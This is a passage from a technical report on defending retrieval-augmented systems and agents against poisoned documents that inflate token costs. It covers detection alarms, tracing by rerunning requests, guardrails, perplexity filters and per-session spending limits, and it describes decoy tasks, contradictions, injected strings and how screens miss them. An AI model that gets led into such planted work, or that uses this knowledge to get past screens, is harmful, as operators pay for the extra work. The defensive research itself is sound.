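Suppose all ten attacked queries in the second row of the table retrieved the same document. The alarm would flag about nine of them. An ordinary document retrieved for ten queries would average only 0.1 flags, with about a 2 in a million chance of four or more. If the service had 50,000 such documents, a rule that reported any document with at least four flags in a day would wrongly report an ordinary one about once every ten days. It would almost certainly report the poisoned document on the first day.

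Grouping alarms by document also helps detect modest inflation, if the operator waits longer. An alarm that caught only 30% of attacked queries would flag an attacker's document about 30 times in 100 retrievals, compared with once for an ordinary document.

These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but often they aren't. A document about a difficult subject attracts difficult questions. If 20% of its normal queries set off the alarm, the document would have a 12% chance of getting at least four flags in ten queries. The operator should therefore compare each document with others that answer similar questions. A genuine document may also collect flags because the system often retrieves it alongside the poisoned one.

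An attacker can weaken this method by writing a separate document for each query, as Liu and colleagues did in their tests. Grouping the documents by author, website or upload date may still reveal that they are connected.

### Tracing the cost to a document

Once the operator has a suspicious request, it can rerun the request without each retrieved document in turn. If T is the average number of tokens with all the documents and T₋ᵢ is the average without document *i*, the document's contribution is

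T − T₋ᵢ

The reruns should use the logged prompt with the document removed and nothing put in its place. A new search would retrieve a replacement, which could itself change the token count.

With five documents and five runs per version, this takes 30 model calls. If one document caused all the inflation in the earlier worked example, the 25 runs that included it would cost 9 cents each and the five without it 2.45 cents each, or about $2.37 in total. The operator can reduce this total by starting with the document with the most flags. If no removal lowers the cost, the question itself may be hard.

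A contradiction needs at least two documents, so removing either the false one or the genuine one may lower the cost. The test finds the conflict, but someone still has to check which document is wrong. The test can also miss a pair of poisoned documents, because when the operator removes only one, the other keeps the cost high. Removing documents in pairs, or testing each one alone, can reveal such pairs.

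Agents are harder to test because a missing page can change every later search. The operator has to repeat the whole session with the page blocked, preferably replaying recorded results from other tools. More runs are also needed to separate the page's effect from normal variation.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) uses a similar approach to trace wrong answers. Its system, RAGCharacter, saves the exact prompt and the position of each retrieved passage. After a wrong answer, it hides up to five passages, one at a time, and reruns the model each time. It then does the same with sentences and phrases in the most influential passage. An operator could adapt this method to trace high costs by measuring how much the token count falls at each step instead of how the answer changes.

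### Existing methods for tracing poisoned documents

The main tracing methods were designed to find the text behind wrong answers or refusals, and none of the four discussed here was tested on cost attacks. RAGCharacter's average F1 score for locating planted text ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. An F1 score of 1 means the system marked exactly the planted characters. Methods that mark whole passages scored below 0.35.

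*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer. A language model checks whether each retrieved text encourages that answer. RAGForensics removes the texts the model flags and searches again until it has a full set of results that look clean. In tests of three attacks on three question sets, it classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones.

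The method would work badly on a cost attack that leaves the answer correct, because looking for texts that encourage the answer would turn up the genuine documents that support it.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which also examines documents ranked below those given to the model. It scores each text by its similarity to the question, its relevance, and how likely it is to lead to the wrong answer, then sorts the texts into two groups. In tests of nine attacks, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin missed almost none of the documents meant to cause refusals, while RAGForensics missed 54% to 87%.

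RAGOrigin explicitly excludes cases where the system answers correctly, so it does not cover most cost attacks. Its similarity and relevance scores might still help an operator narrow down a long list of suspect documents, but its third score would need to measure added tokens instead.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a detection method that doesn't need a reported error. Before the model answers, TRACE looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of normal queries. The false-alarm rate reached 39% on a small set of queries whose genuine documents agreed with one another. TRACE needs access to the model's gradients. It also relies on repetition, which the PoisonedRAG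 attacks created by planting five documents per question, and which a single decoy or contradiction would not create.

Rerunning the request without each document in turn is the most direct method available for cost attacks. It measures the added cost and works whether or not the answer is correct.

### Quarantine and re-indexing

When the reruns point to a document, the operator should exclude it from retrieval but keep a copy. Staff can use the copy, the document's source and the logged prompts to help decide whether it was an attack, and can restore the document if it wasn't.

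Zhang, Xin and colleagues warn that when an operator removes one poisoned document, others ranked just below the cutoff may move up to take its place. The operator should repeat the search, as RAGForensics does, until the results look clean and the token count returns to normal. The operator should also look for similar text from the same author or website.

The operator then has to remove everything the system derived from the document, including every chunk in the index, any graph entries or summaries, and copies in caches and saved conversations. If the system collects pages automatically, the next crawl could bring the document back, so the operator should block the page until someone has reviewed it. Blocking only the exact text would fail if the attacker changed a word.

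Removing a whole passage can also discard useful information, so Cui and Liu recommend finding the exact harmful text. They note, however, that an attack may still work if the operator leaves a short piece of that text in the collection. A restored page needs a new index entry and another cost test.

Even a low rate of false quarantines can affect many users. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a filter on an agent's stored memories wrongly dropped about 2.2% of the memories it checked, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An outside reviewer and one of the researchers examined 50 of the dropped memories and found a good reason for removing only two. The losses had no detectable effect on accuracy in that test, but a document that is the only source for an answer would be harder to replace.

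After re-indexing, the operator should rerun the affected queries and a sample of unrelated ones through the full pipeline. If costs fall but answers get worse, the removed document may have been a legitimate source in a real dispute. The operator might then restore it and accept the extra reasoning.

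## Screening retrieved text before the model reads it

Tracing finds a poisoned document only after it has made some queries more expensive. Screening is meant to remove the document earlier, either when it enters the collection or after retrieval but before the model reads it. Researchers built most screens to prevent wrong answers or catch injected commands, so few tests show whether they also reduce token use.

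### Controlling what enters the collection

Checking documents before indexing them is cheapest because the operator pays once per document instead of once per query. Suppose a small model costs $0.20 per million input tokens, a tenth of the price in the earlier worked example. Checking 100,000 chunks of 500 tokens before indexing would cost $10, while checking 7,000 tokens of retrieved text for each of 100,000 daily queries would cost $140 a day.

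At this stage the host can also limit a document's length, drop near-duplicates, and hold text from outsiders until someone reviews it. A downloaded collection needs the same checks, since DrainCode's attacker publishes a poisoned collection. But the host doesn't yet know which query will retrieve the document or what else will be in the prompt. It also can't check the live web in advance, though it can store the result for each page and recheck only when the text changes.

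Giving less weight to doubtful sources may not be enough. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a soft trust score on a system that detects network attacks. At poisoning rates of 10% and 30%, the score alone gave the same results as no defense. Excluding all unreviewed text is stricter, but it delays new information from reaching users.

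### Reranking for relevance

A reranker ranks text by how well it helps answer the query, so it may remove a generic decoy. It gives little protection against a document on the right subject, and in the shopping tests described earlier it moved many attacked products up the list. The operator usually runs a reranker anyway, so any protection it gives adds no cost.

Combining embedding search with keyword search might help. *RAGuard* (2026) found that documents written to mislead an embedding retriever had almost no effect on BM25, a keyword retriever. The attack never succeeded when 5 to 20% of the collection was poisoned, and succeeded 1.1% of the time at 30%. But these tests did not include PoisonedRAG, whose documents can contain the query word for word and would probably rank well under BM25 too. Yin and colleagues found a much smaller difference between retrievers. BM25 retrieved 77%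 of their attacked product pages, and an embedding model retrieved 83%.

### Guardrails that look for attacks

The guardrails Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard missed Kumar and colleagues' generic decoy, a mathematics puzzle. These programs check for signs such as strange strings or content that breaks a policy, and the puzzle has neither.

Guardrails also miss many attacks that do try to redirect the model. Yin and colleagues tested three guardrails on altered product pages, then trained one further on examples from 104 queries. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. Half the test documents contained attacks.

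| Type of attack text | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt Guard 2 with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 21% | 2% | 96% | 99% |
| Text refined by a language model (three attacks) | 11–20% | 1–42% | Under 1% | 95–99% |
| Strings optimized with gradients (three attacks) | 21–74% | 1–2% | 1–81% | 90–99% |

The extra training made a large difference, but the test used the same seven kinds of attack as the training, so it doesn't show that the guard would recognize a new kind, such as a decoy problem.

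False alarms make up a larger share of flagged documents when attacks are rare. With one attacked document for every nine clean ones, about 29% of the documents that the trained guard flagged were clean. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the changed mix, but the mix alone would give only about 20%, so the guard probably also flagged a larger share of clean documents in this test. The 29% figure implies a rate of roughly 4.5%. At that rate, a query that retrieved ten clean documents would lose at least one about 37% of the time, if the errors were independent. If one document in a thousand were attacked, about 98% of the documents removed would be clean.

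Prompt Guard 2 has only 86 million parameters, so it takes little compute to run. Operators could train it on decoys written for their own collections, but should first measure how many genuine exercises, tutorials and puzzles it removes.

### Improbable text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

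A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter removes text that scores above a threshold. Scoring the text requires one pass through a model, which can be small, and no text generation.

Measuring perplexity over a long document can hide a short attack string. Suppose a 500-token code snippet has a perplexity of 4, and an attacker replaces 20 of its tokens with ones that each have a probability of 1 in 3,000. The perplexity of the whole snippet rises only to about 5.2, which is normal for code. A filter that scored 20 tokens at a time would flag the attack string, which has a perplexity of 3,000, but it would also flag harmless strings such as encryption keys and compressed data.

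Wang and colleagues tested three detectors on DrainCode's snippets. The first was a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that used the model's internal representations of each snippet. The second measured perplexity, and the third was CodeBERT, a small code model they trained further for this task. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a poisoned snippet a higher score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

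| Detector | RepoEval accuracy | RepoEval AUC | Odex accuracy | Odex AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 37% | 0.75 | 30% | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 29% | 0.41 | 28% | 0.58 |
| CodeBERT | 62% | 0.82 | 51% | 0.78 |

Perplexity failed on both measures. Wang and colleagues explain that the surrounding code keeps the snippet's overall score normal, as in the example above. The SVM's accuracy was poor, but its AUC of 0.75 means it usually ranked poisoned snippets above clean ones, so a better threshold might have made it more useful.

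CodeBERT found 68% of the poisoned snippets on both sets of tasks, but 41% of its alerts on RepoEval and 52% on Odex were false. It also reads at most 512 tokens, so it can miss a string later in a long file. The host could split files into overlapping pieces, but would then have to run CodeBERT more times.

Perplexity is even less useful against decoys and contradictions in ordinary prose, because no part of the text has to look strange.

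### Filtering and paraphrasing with a language model

Unlike a perplexity score, a language model can judge what a text is about. The host can ask it to keep only the material relevant to the user's question, or to paraphrase everything to try to disrupt a planted task. Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on MuSR, with GPT-4o as the filter. The last column shows how closely the answers stuck to the user's question.

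| Defense | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Kept to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No attack | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | Page-specific | 450 | 30% | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | Page-specific | 820 | 40% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% | 100% |

After filtering, page-specific decoys no longer raised token use above normal, but accuracy was half its normal level. The filter probably removed needed facts along with the planted task.

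Filtering made the generic attack more harmful. The model still used almost six times its normal number of reasoning tokens, and its answers were unrelated to the question. The filter may have kept the decoy and removed the story. Generic decoys can include a claim that the decoy task is essential to answering the user, which would make a relevance filter more likely to keep them.

Paraphrasing did better. It brought reasoning below normal with generic decoys, and reasoning was 1.5 times normal with page-specific ones. The table has no result for page-specific decoys without a defense, so it is unclear how much of their effect either defense removed.

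These results are weak evidence. Kumar and colleagues don't say how many questions they used, but every accuracy figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten. A fall from 60% to 50% would then be a difference of one question. Accuracy on the murder mysteries also rose from 60% to 100% when they added the decoy without a defense, an improvement the decoy is unlikely to have caused.

The paper also gives two accuracy figures for filtering page-specific decoys, 40% in the text and 30% in the table. The text calls the filter effective at removing decoys, although runs with generic decoys still used 3,030 tokens after filtering. The conclusion describes common defenses as largely ineffective, which doesn't fit the result for paraphrasing generic decoys.

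Page-specific decoys may also matter more than the earlier tests on o1 suggested. In a newer test, GPT-5 used 13,600 reasoning tokens with page-specific decoys that had not yet been refined to raise the cost, compared with 3,600 with generic ones. At $10 per million tokens, that is 13.6 cents compared with 3.6 cents.

### Why contradictions are hardest to screen

A contradictory document can be relevant, fluent and free of instructions. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that a defense based only on a text's surface features relies on what the attacker controls. To remove the right document, a screen has to determine which claim is true, and that is often the user's question.

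Suppose a museum has changed its closing time from six o'clock to five. The system retrieves three old pages that list six, the museum's new notice, and a planted page that lists four. A filter that keeps only the pages with the most common time would remove the planted page, but also the new notice, which is the only correct one. The model would reason less but give the wrong answer.

Attackers can imitate a correction. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one document describing the true answer as outdated and a false one as current. The documents in ToxicRAG's own attack also explain the supposed change and cite authorities that appear independent. An honest update can have all these features.

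*GuardRAG* (2026) screens documents in groups rather than one at a time. It retrieves extra documents, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and drops suspicious groups, all without extra language model calls. According to the paper, the method is weak when the system retrieves only a few poisoned documents, and it may remove legitimate sources that agree closely. Liu and colleagues raised costs with one planted document per query, which would leave little or no group to find.

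More thorough checks take longer. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) compares documents using a second embedding model, looks for text that joins a retrieval trigger to a payload, and then has a language model check for consistency. The researchers tested it against an attacker who knew the design and reworded documents to avoid the second check. The consistency check cut this attacker's success rate from 32% to 15% on Natural Questions and raised accuracy on clean data by 18 percentage points, but it added about 16 to 19 seconds per query.

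For a cost attack, that delay could add more waiting time than the attack itself. In the earlier worked example, an attack adds 65.5 seconds to each affected query. If it reached 6% of 100,000 daily queries, users would wait an extra 393,000 seconds in total. A check that added 17.5 seconds to every query would add 1.75 million seconds.

Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the answer. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), other agents read the documents and pass only claims to that model. This would probably keep a decoy's instructions from the final model, but an agent still has to read them and could do the extra work they call for. The final model could still receive two conflicting claims.

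An operator may do better to keep conflicting passages and give the model each source's date and author. This could help the model resolve the conflict sooner without hiding evidence from it, though the operator would need to test whether it lowers token use.

### Models that ignore planted tasks

Developers can also train a model to treat retrieved text as information rather than instructions. This adds no separate screening call, and it could help with decoys if the model learned to ignore unrelated tasks. It would do little against a contradiction, which contains no instructions.

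Kumar and colleagues didn't test this training separately, but they did compare older and newer models. They conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, though this depends on which models they compare. They base the conclusion on GPT-5, which used 3,610 reasoning tokens under attack, and the older o3-mini, which used 2,180. But o1, which is older than both, used 7,150 in the same test. Claude Fable 5 did use far more tokens than Claude 3.7 (3,900 versus 1,710). At the price they give for Fable 5, $50 per million tokens, those 3,900 tokens cost 19.5 cents.

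The coding-agent tests described earlier show why an operator should count all output. The tests covered decoys in README files, code and skill files, and the agents passed every unit test with and without them.

| Agent | Reasoning tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 186 → 729–795 | 2,657 → 7,471–9,929 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 253–622 | 2,495 → 5,314–10,545 |
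| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 7,269–9,175 | 182 → 389–1,398 |

Claude Code's output more than doubled with decoys in either README files or code, though its reasoning barely increased. Kumar and colleagues call it more robust because of the small increase in reasoning, but part of the work had moved from reasoning to the scripts that the agents wrote to solve the decoy.

### When a screen costs more than the attack

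An operator pays for a screen on every query it checks, but saves money only on the attacked ones. If a screen costs *c* per query, stops a share *d* of attacks, and each attack would have added *A*, it saves money when the share of queries under attack is greater than

c / (d × A)

In the worked example, *A* is 6.55 cents. Suppose each screen stops 80% of attacks, and 7,000 of the 8,000 input tokens are retrieved text. The main model's prices are unchanged, and the small model's prices are a tenth of those.

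| Screen | Cost per query | Cost per day for 100,000 queries | Share of queries under attack needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast local check, 35 milliseconds | 0.0005 cents | $0.50 | 0.01% |
| Small model marks passages to drop | 0.145 cents | $145 | 2.8% |
| Small model paraphrases everything | 0.84 cents | $840 | 16% |
| Main model paraphrases everything | 8.4 cents | $8,400 | Never |
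| Main model runs five extra times | 12.25 cents | $12,250 | Never |

Paraphrasing is expensive because the model has to rewrite all 7,000 tokens. Using the main model for this would cost more than the attack, even if the attack affected every query.

The first row assumes a GPU that costs 50 cents an hour and uses the upper end of the time range in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, where the defense took about 5 to 35 milliseconds and generation took 1,866 milliseconds. That defense was not clearly useful, because the part that pushed suspicious documents down the ranking slightly lowered the system's F1 score under attack, compared with no defense. A cheap check therefore needs testing before an operator assumes it will stop 80% of attacks.

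The last row is based on RAGuard, which runs the generator six times per query when the system retrieves five documents. The paper suggests ways to reduce this, such as stopping early. The real cost could be higher during an attack. If the planted document caused the full increase in all six runs, the query would cost 54 cents, compared with 9 cents without the screen.

Any screen that uses a language model has this weakness, because the screening model may solve the decoy too. The host can reduce the risk by turning reasoning off and limiting the output to a short list of passages to drop.

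Attacks also don't happen every day. The forum thread in the earlier ranking could add $393 a day by reaching 6% of queries. The small model that marks passages would prevent $314 of that and cost $145 a day to run. If it ran all year, it would save money only if attacks of this size happened on at least 46% of days. These figures leave out the cost of slow or wrong answers, which may justify a screen even if it costs more than it saves in tokens.

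The operator can lower the cost by screening only text that outsiders can write. If such text made up 1,000 of the 7,000 retrieved tokens, the daily cost would fall from $145 to about $21. Screening would then save money if attacks reached about 0.4% of queries.

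## Limiting tokens, turns and spending per request

The host can cap how much the model writes, how many calls an agent makes and how much is spent on each request. A poisoned document that gets past every screen can then add only as much cost as these caps allow. The caps don't depend on recognizing an attack, so they also apply to methods that nobody has published yet.

Gu and colleagues contrast host-enforced caps with detection. An attacker can keep rewriting a document until a detector misses it, but no rewording lets a model exceed the cap. A cap also cuts off legitimate requests that need more than it allows, and the operator determines how many are affected when it sets the threshold.

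In the earlier worked example, an attack raises output to 7,400 tokens and the cost of a query to 9 cents. A cap of 3,000 output tokens would hold that cost to 4.6 cents. But if the hardest 1% of genuine questions need more than 8,000 tokens, as in the monitoring example, a service with 100,000 queries a day would also cut off at least 1,000 answers to genuine questions each day, and probably many more. A cap of 8,000 would cut off only those 1,000, but it would not affect the attack, which uses 7,400 tokens.

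The harm to an honest user depends on what the model was doing when the cap stopped it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach a correct solution long before they stop, so cutting off the rest may do little harm. But *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) points out that uniform pressure to reason less reduces useful exploration as well as redundant checking. An operator can measure the loss by running its hardest genuine queries with and without the cap.

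### Capping the output

Wang and colleagues tested output caps directly by running DrainCode, the attack that keeps code models generating, on DeepSeek-Coder with four limits. The first row gives the results without an attack.

| Output limit | RepoEval tokens | RepoEval energy (kilojoules) | RepoEval tests passed | Odex tokens | Odex energy (kilojoules) | Odex tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
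| 1,024, no attack | 314 | 3.3 | 33.1% | 83 | 0.7 | 31.5% |
| 256 | 251 | 3.4 | 28.7% | 255 | 3.9 | 31.1% |
| 512 | 488 | 4.0 | 28.9% | 511 | 4.0 | 30.9% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 8.5 | 31.9% | 890 | 8.1 | 31.1% |
| 2,048 | 1,846 | 14.8 | 29.6% | 2,038 | 14.4 | 30.7% |

Output length under attack closely followed the token limit. With a limit of 256 tokens on RepoEval, the attacked model wrote fewer tokens than it normally did without an attack, and the GPU used about the same energy. Latency was still a third higher (20.2 seconds compared with 15.3). This is odd for a shorter output, and the paper doesn't explain it.

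On RepoEval, the lowest token limit removed nearly all the attack's extra energy use. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that truncation doesn't neutralize the attack, because the model still passed 28.7% of the tests, but a pass rate measures whether the code works rather than how much energy was used. Their conclusion fits Odex better, because normal answers there average only 83 tokens, so a limit of 256 still let the attack triple the output and use five times the energy. An operator should therefore set the limit relative to the normal length of each kind of answer.

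The lowest limit, 256, may have reduced accuracy on RepoEval, where the pass rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than at 1,024. But the pass rate was also 2.3 points lower at 2,048 than at 1,024, so some of the difference is probably chance. The 256 limit was not tested without an attack, so its effect on honest users is unknown.

A cap can do more damage with a reasoning model, because hidden reasoning usually counts toward the limit. If the model works on a decoy first, it may reach the cap before it starts the answer. Kumar and colleagues note that the customer may then pay for an incomplete or empty response. With the 3,000-token cap above, each failed attempt costs 4.6 cents, so a failed retry brings the total to 9.2 cents, slightly more than the attack would have cost with no cap. A host should retry at most once, perhaps leaving out text that outsiders can write.

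A reasoning budget avoids some empty answers by ending only the reasoning and making the model move on to its answer. Operators who run their own models can set one in recent versions of the serving software vLLM. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this feature with a budget of 32,000 tokens because two small Qwen models sometimes reasoned without stopping. That many tokens would cost 32 cents at $10 per million. A budget that high stops runaway outputs but wouldn't affect a decoy that adds 7,000 tokens. A tighter budget would limit the cost of the decoy, but the model might then have to answer before it had thought about the user's question.

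Asking a model to keep its reasoning short does not reliably limit its output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that requesting a reasoning length in the prompt did not control how much the tested models wrote, and recommends a token cap or a forced end to reasoning. Gu and colleagues cite a method in which a plain instruction to be concise shortened responses by about 48%, with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. Such an instruction could lower costs in normal use, but they caution that its effect on deliberate attacks is unknown.

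### Setting the reasoning effort

Providers also offer controls over reasoning. *ORBIT* (2026) divides these into token budgets, which set a fixed ceiling (citing Anthropic), and effort levels such as low and high, which only guide the model (citing OpenAI). By September 2026 Anthropic's documentation also had a page on effort, which *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites. These settings change between models, so an operator should check the provider's current documentation to see whether a setting is a ceiling or only guidance, and then test it.

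Kumar and colleagues used a generic decoy to test the effort setting on o1, a 2024 model. The last column uses a rate of $10 per million output tokens.

| Effort | Reasoning tokens without the attack | Reasoning tokens with the attack | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 4.6 cents |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 6.6 cents |
| High | 810 | 10,180 | 9.4 cents |

Low reasoning effort halved the added cost compared with high effort, so it is worth using where answers stay good enough. But it did not cap token use. Under attack, o1 at low effort used about six times as many reasoning tokens as it normally used at high effort. The evidence is also limited, because the test probably used the same five questions as the earlier comparison of decoys, whose figures match those for medium effort here.

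Some systems choose the effort for each request automatically. If that choice depends on the retrieved documents, an attacker can write text that makes the request look difficult. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the effort from the user's question alone. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes several routing methods that could do this, because they pick a reasoning mode from the question before generation starts. It also describes early-exit methods, which decide during generation whether to stop. By then the model has read the poisoned text, so an attacker might be able to influence that decision too.

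Kumar and colleagues didn't test their suggestion. Its main weakness is that a simple question can have difficult sources. A question about a city's population looks easy, but if the sources disagree, a model at low effort might accept the wrong figure.

### Four limits for agents

A cap on each call is not enough for a search agent, because the agent can keep making calls and rereads its retained results each time. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues propose four limits, D1 to D4, that the host checks before it sends a tool result back to the model. They tested three settings:

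| Limit | What the host checks | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, prompt size | Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| | Input tokens per call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| D2, growth | Tokens added since the last call | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| | Added tokens as a multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| D3, rounds | Rounds of tool use in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
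| | Tool calls in one round | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| D4, spending | Cost of the session so far | 5 cents | 10 cents | 50 cents |

The multiple in D2 applies only when the prompt has grown by more than 2,000 tokens. Without that condition, a session with a very short first prompt would trigger the limit almost immediately.

Zhang and colleagues replayed the token counts from 41 recorded attacks, and the limits stopped all of them at every setting. The growth limit triggered first in 40 cases. Without it, five of the six kinds of attack ran two to four rounds longer, and between 4 and 15 times as much of the attack got through. In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacked sessions before the next model call. The provider rejected the other two because the prompts were too large.

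The recorded attackers didn't know the thresholds, so Zhang and colleagues also constructed sequences designed to stay just below the growth limit. One added 9,999 tokens per call, one fewer than would trigger the moderate setting. The prompt-size limit stopped it on the third call, after it had cost 10.3 cents. The most expensive of the seven sequences cost 10.5 cents.

An attacker who knows the limits can therefore still spend about 10 cents of the operator's money per session, compared with a normal median of 1.4 cents. The compromised search service in the earlier example, which reaches 12,000 queries a day, would lose about $1,100 a day instead of $9,700.

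### How often the limits stop honest work

False stops varied much more than the attack results did. These figures use the moderate setting, with two revised versions for comparison:

| Limit | Honest workload | Sessions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| D2, the growth alarm described earlier | 1,050 runs of mixed tasks | 2 |
| D3, fixed | 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps | 60 |
| D3, tied to prompt growth | The same 60 workflows | 0 |
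| D4, fixed at 10 cents | The same 60 workflows | 7 |
| D4, fixed at 10 cents | 24 other workflows of 10 steps | 9 |
| D4, rising to 16 cents with progress | The same 24 workflows | 0 |

The fixed limit on rounds stopped every long workflow at the sixth round. Zhang and colleagues revised it to apply only when the retained text is also growing. The revised limit caused no false stops, but they designed it using these same 60 workflows, so that result is probably optimistic. A loop that returned very little text each time might run longer under the revised limit, until its total cost triggered D4.

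The fixed spending limit was wasteful in a different way. It stopped nine 10-step workflows, all after they had completed nine steps, so the operator paid for nearly the whole job and got no answer. In the revised version, the host raised the limit to 13 cents after verifying seven completed steps and to 16 cents after verifying ten. It ignored progress reports from the model or a tool, since an attacker could fake them.

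The revised version completed 22 of the 24 workflows, compared with 13 under the fixed limit. It cost more per session (11.3 cents versus 9.9) but less per completed workflow (12.3 cents versus 18.3). However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the revised version also allowed more spending, so the test can't show whether checking progress helped. A fixed limit of 16 cents might have done as well.

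Few tool developers have built in such limits. Zhang and colleagues audited the full code of 95 public projects for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Seventeen projects had at least one of the four kinds of limit, only one limited cost, and none had all four. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of the protocol's Python toolkit, who replied that the host application is responsible for limiting what returns to the model. Operators should therefore assume they have to add these limits themselves.

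### Deciding what stays in the conversation

The host can also reduce the cost of every call by keeping less of what earlier calls returned. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping every result in full, deleting all but the latest, and replacing earlier results with short lists of facts. Ordinary code wrote these lists using fixed rules, so they needed no extra model call.

The tests used GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 4 on tasks with three tool steps. In one set of 12 tasks, each new result repeated the facts found so far, so the model didn't need the earlier results. Keeping everything cost 21 to 22% more than the other two policies on GPT-OSS-120B, and 30 to 36% more on Mistral.

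In a second set of 12 tasks, each result contained a record that the model needed at the end. When the host deleted earlier results, each model solved only 2 tasks. With the lists of facts, one solved 11 and the other 10. They did about as well when the host kept every result. Deleting old results is therefore a poor defense for tasks that depend on them. The lists saved money without clearly reducing the number of tasks solved.

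The savings would be larger in longer sessions. In the earlier ten-call example, the agent reads 65,000 input tokens if the host keeps everything. Shortening each earlier result from 1,000 tokens to 100 would reduce that to 32,600 and cut the input cost from 13 cents to 6.5.

Summaries are harder to write for ordinary web pages. The test tasks asked for things like a sum or the highest score, so a fixed rule could pick out the relevant fields. To summarize an article, a host would usually need a language model, which could spend tokens on a decoy or copy the decoy's instructions into the summary. The model could also leave out a detail that becomes important only several searches later.

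### Reserving tokens before each call

The spending limit in D4 counts only what a session has already spent, so the call that crosses the threshold still runs. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system that, before each call, sets aside the most the call could use.

Before each call, the host adds the maximum output length to the number of input tokens and reserves the total from the budget. After the call, it records how many tokens the model used and returns the rest to the budget. It also checks the result before passing it on.

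Reservations matter most when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose 12,000 tokens remain, and two calls each have 4,000 input tokens and may generate up to 3,000 output tokens. If the host checks only the tokens already used, it will start both calls, which together could use 14,000. If it instead reserves 7,000 tokens for the first call, only 5,000 remain, so the second has to wait. If the first call then uses only 4,500, the host has 7,500 left and can start the second.

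At any moment, the full token limit for a task is

limit = used + reserved + subtask budgets + unassigned + recovery pool

where the last three terms count only unspent tokens. The host divides the task into subtasks in advance and gives each one a budget when the work it depends on is complete. It estimates how much a subtask needs from normal runs, compares that with the reservation for the first call, and allows 2% more than the larger figure. A subtask gets this budget only once, even if the agent restarts it or makes a new plan.

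If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host can try to finish it using the recovery pool. The pool holds 10% of the task's tokens and allows three attempts across the whole task. It is never refilled, so an attacker can't get a fresh budget each time they cause an error, as they could in the retry attack on coding agents described earlier.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, most of them in customer service, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but none of these controls. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks on Qwen and used almost the same number of tokens. On DeepSeek, the controlled agent completed 86% and the other 83%.

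The next table gives the results on Qwen for the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without the controls | Tokens per task with the controls | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added to the conversation up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One tool result with 512 kilobytes of extra text | 912,800 | 211,000 | −3 points |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

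The controls worked best against a single enormous result. Against repeated padding, they reduced tokens by 23%, but the agent completed only 43% of tasks instead of 57%. Dividing total tokens by completed tasks gives about 495,000 with the controls and 482,000 without them, so the operator would have paid slightly more per completed task. The false errors added relatively few tokens, so the controls had little to save.

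Averaged over all attack strengths, the controlled agent completed 55 to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and only 21 to 31% without it. An operator who adds strict budgets therefore also needs a way to finish interrupted work.

Chen and colleagues argue that coarse limits are inadequate, but they didn't test any for comparison. A simple cap on the size of tool results might have produced much of the largest saving they reported. Their system also needs an independent way to check that each subtask is complete, such as an order record in a database. A search agent that answers open questions usually has no such record, but it could still use reservations and a fixed allowance for retries.

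### One request under a set of limits

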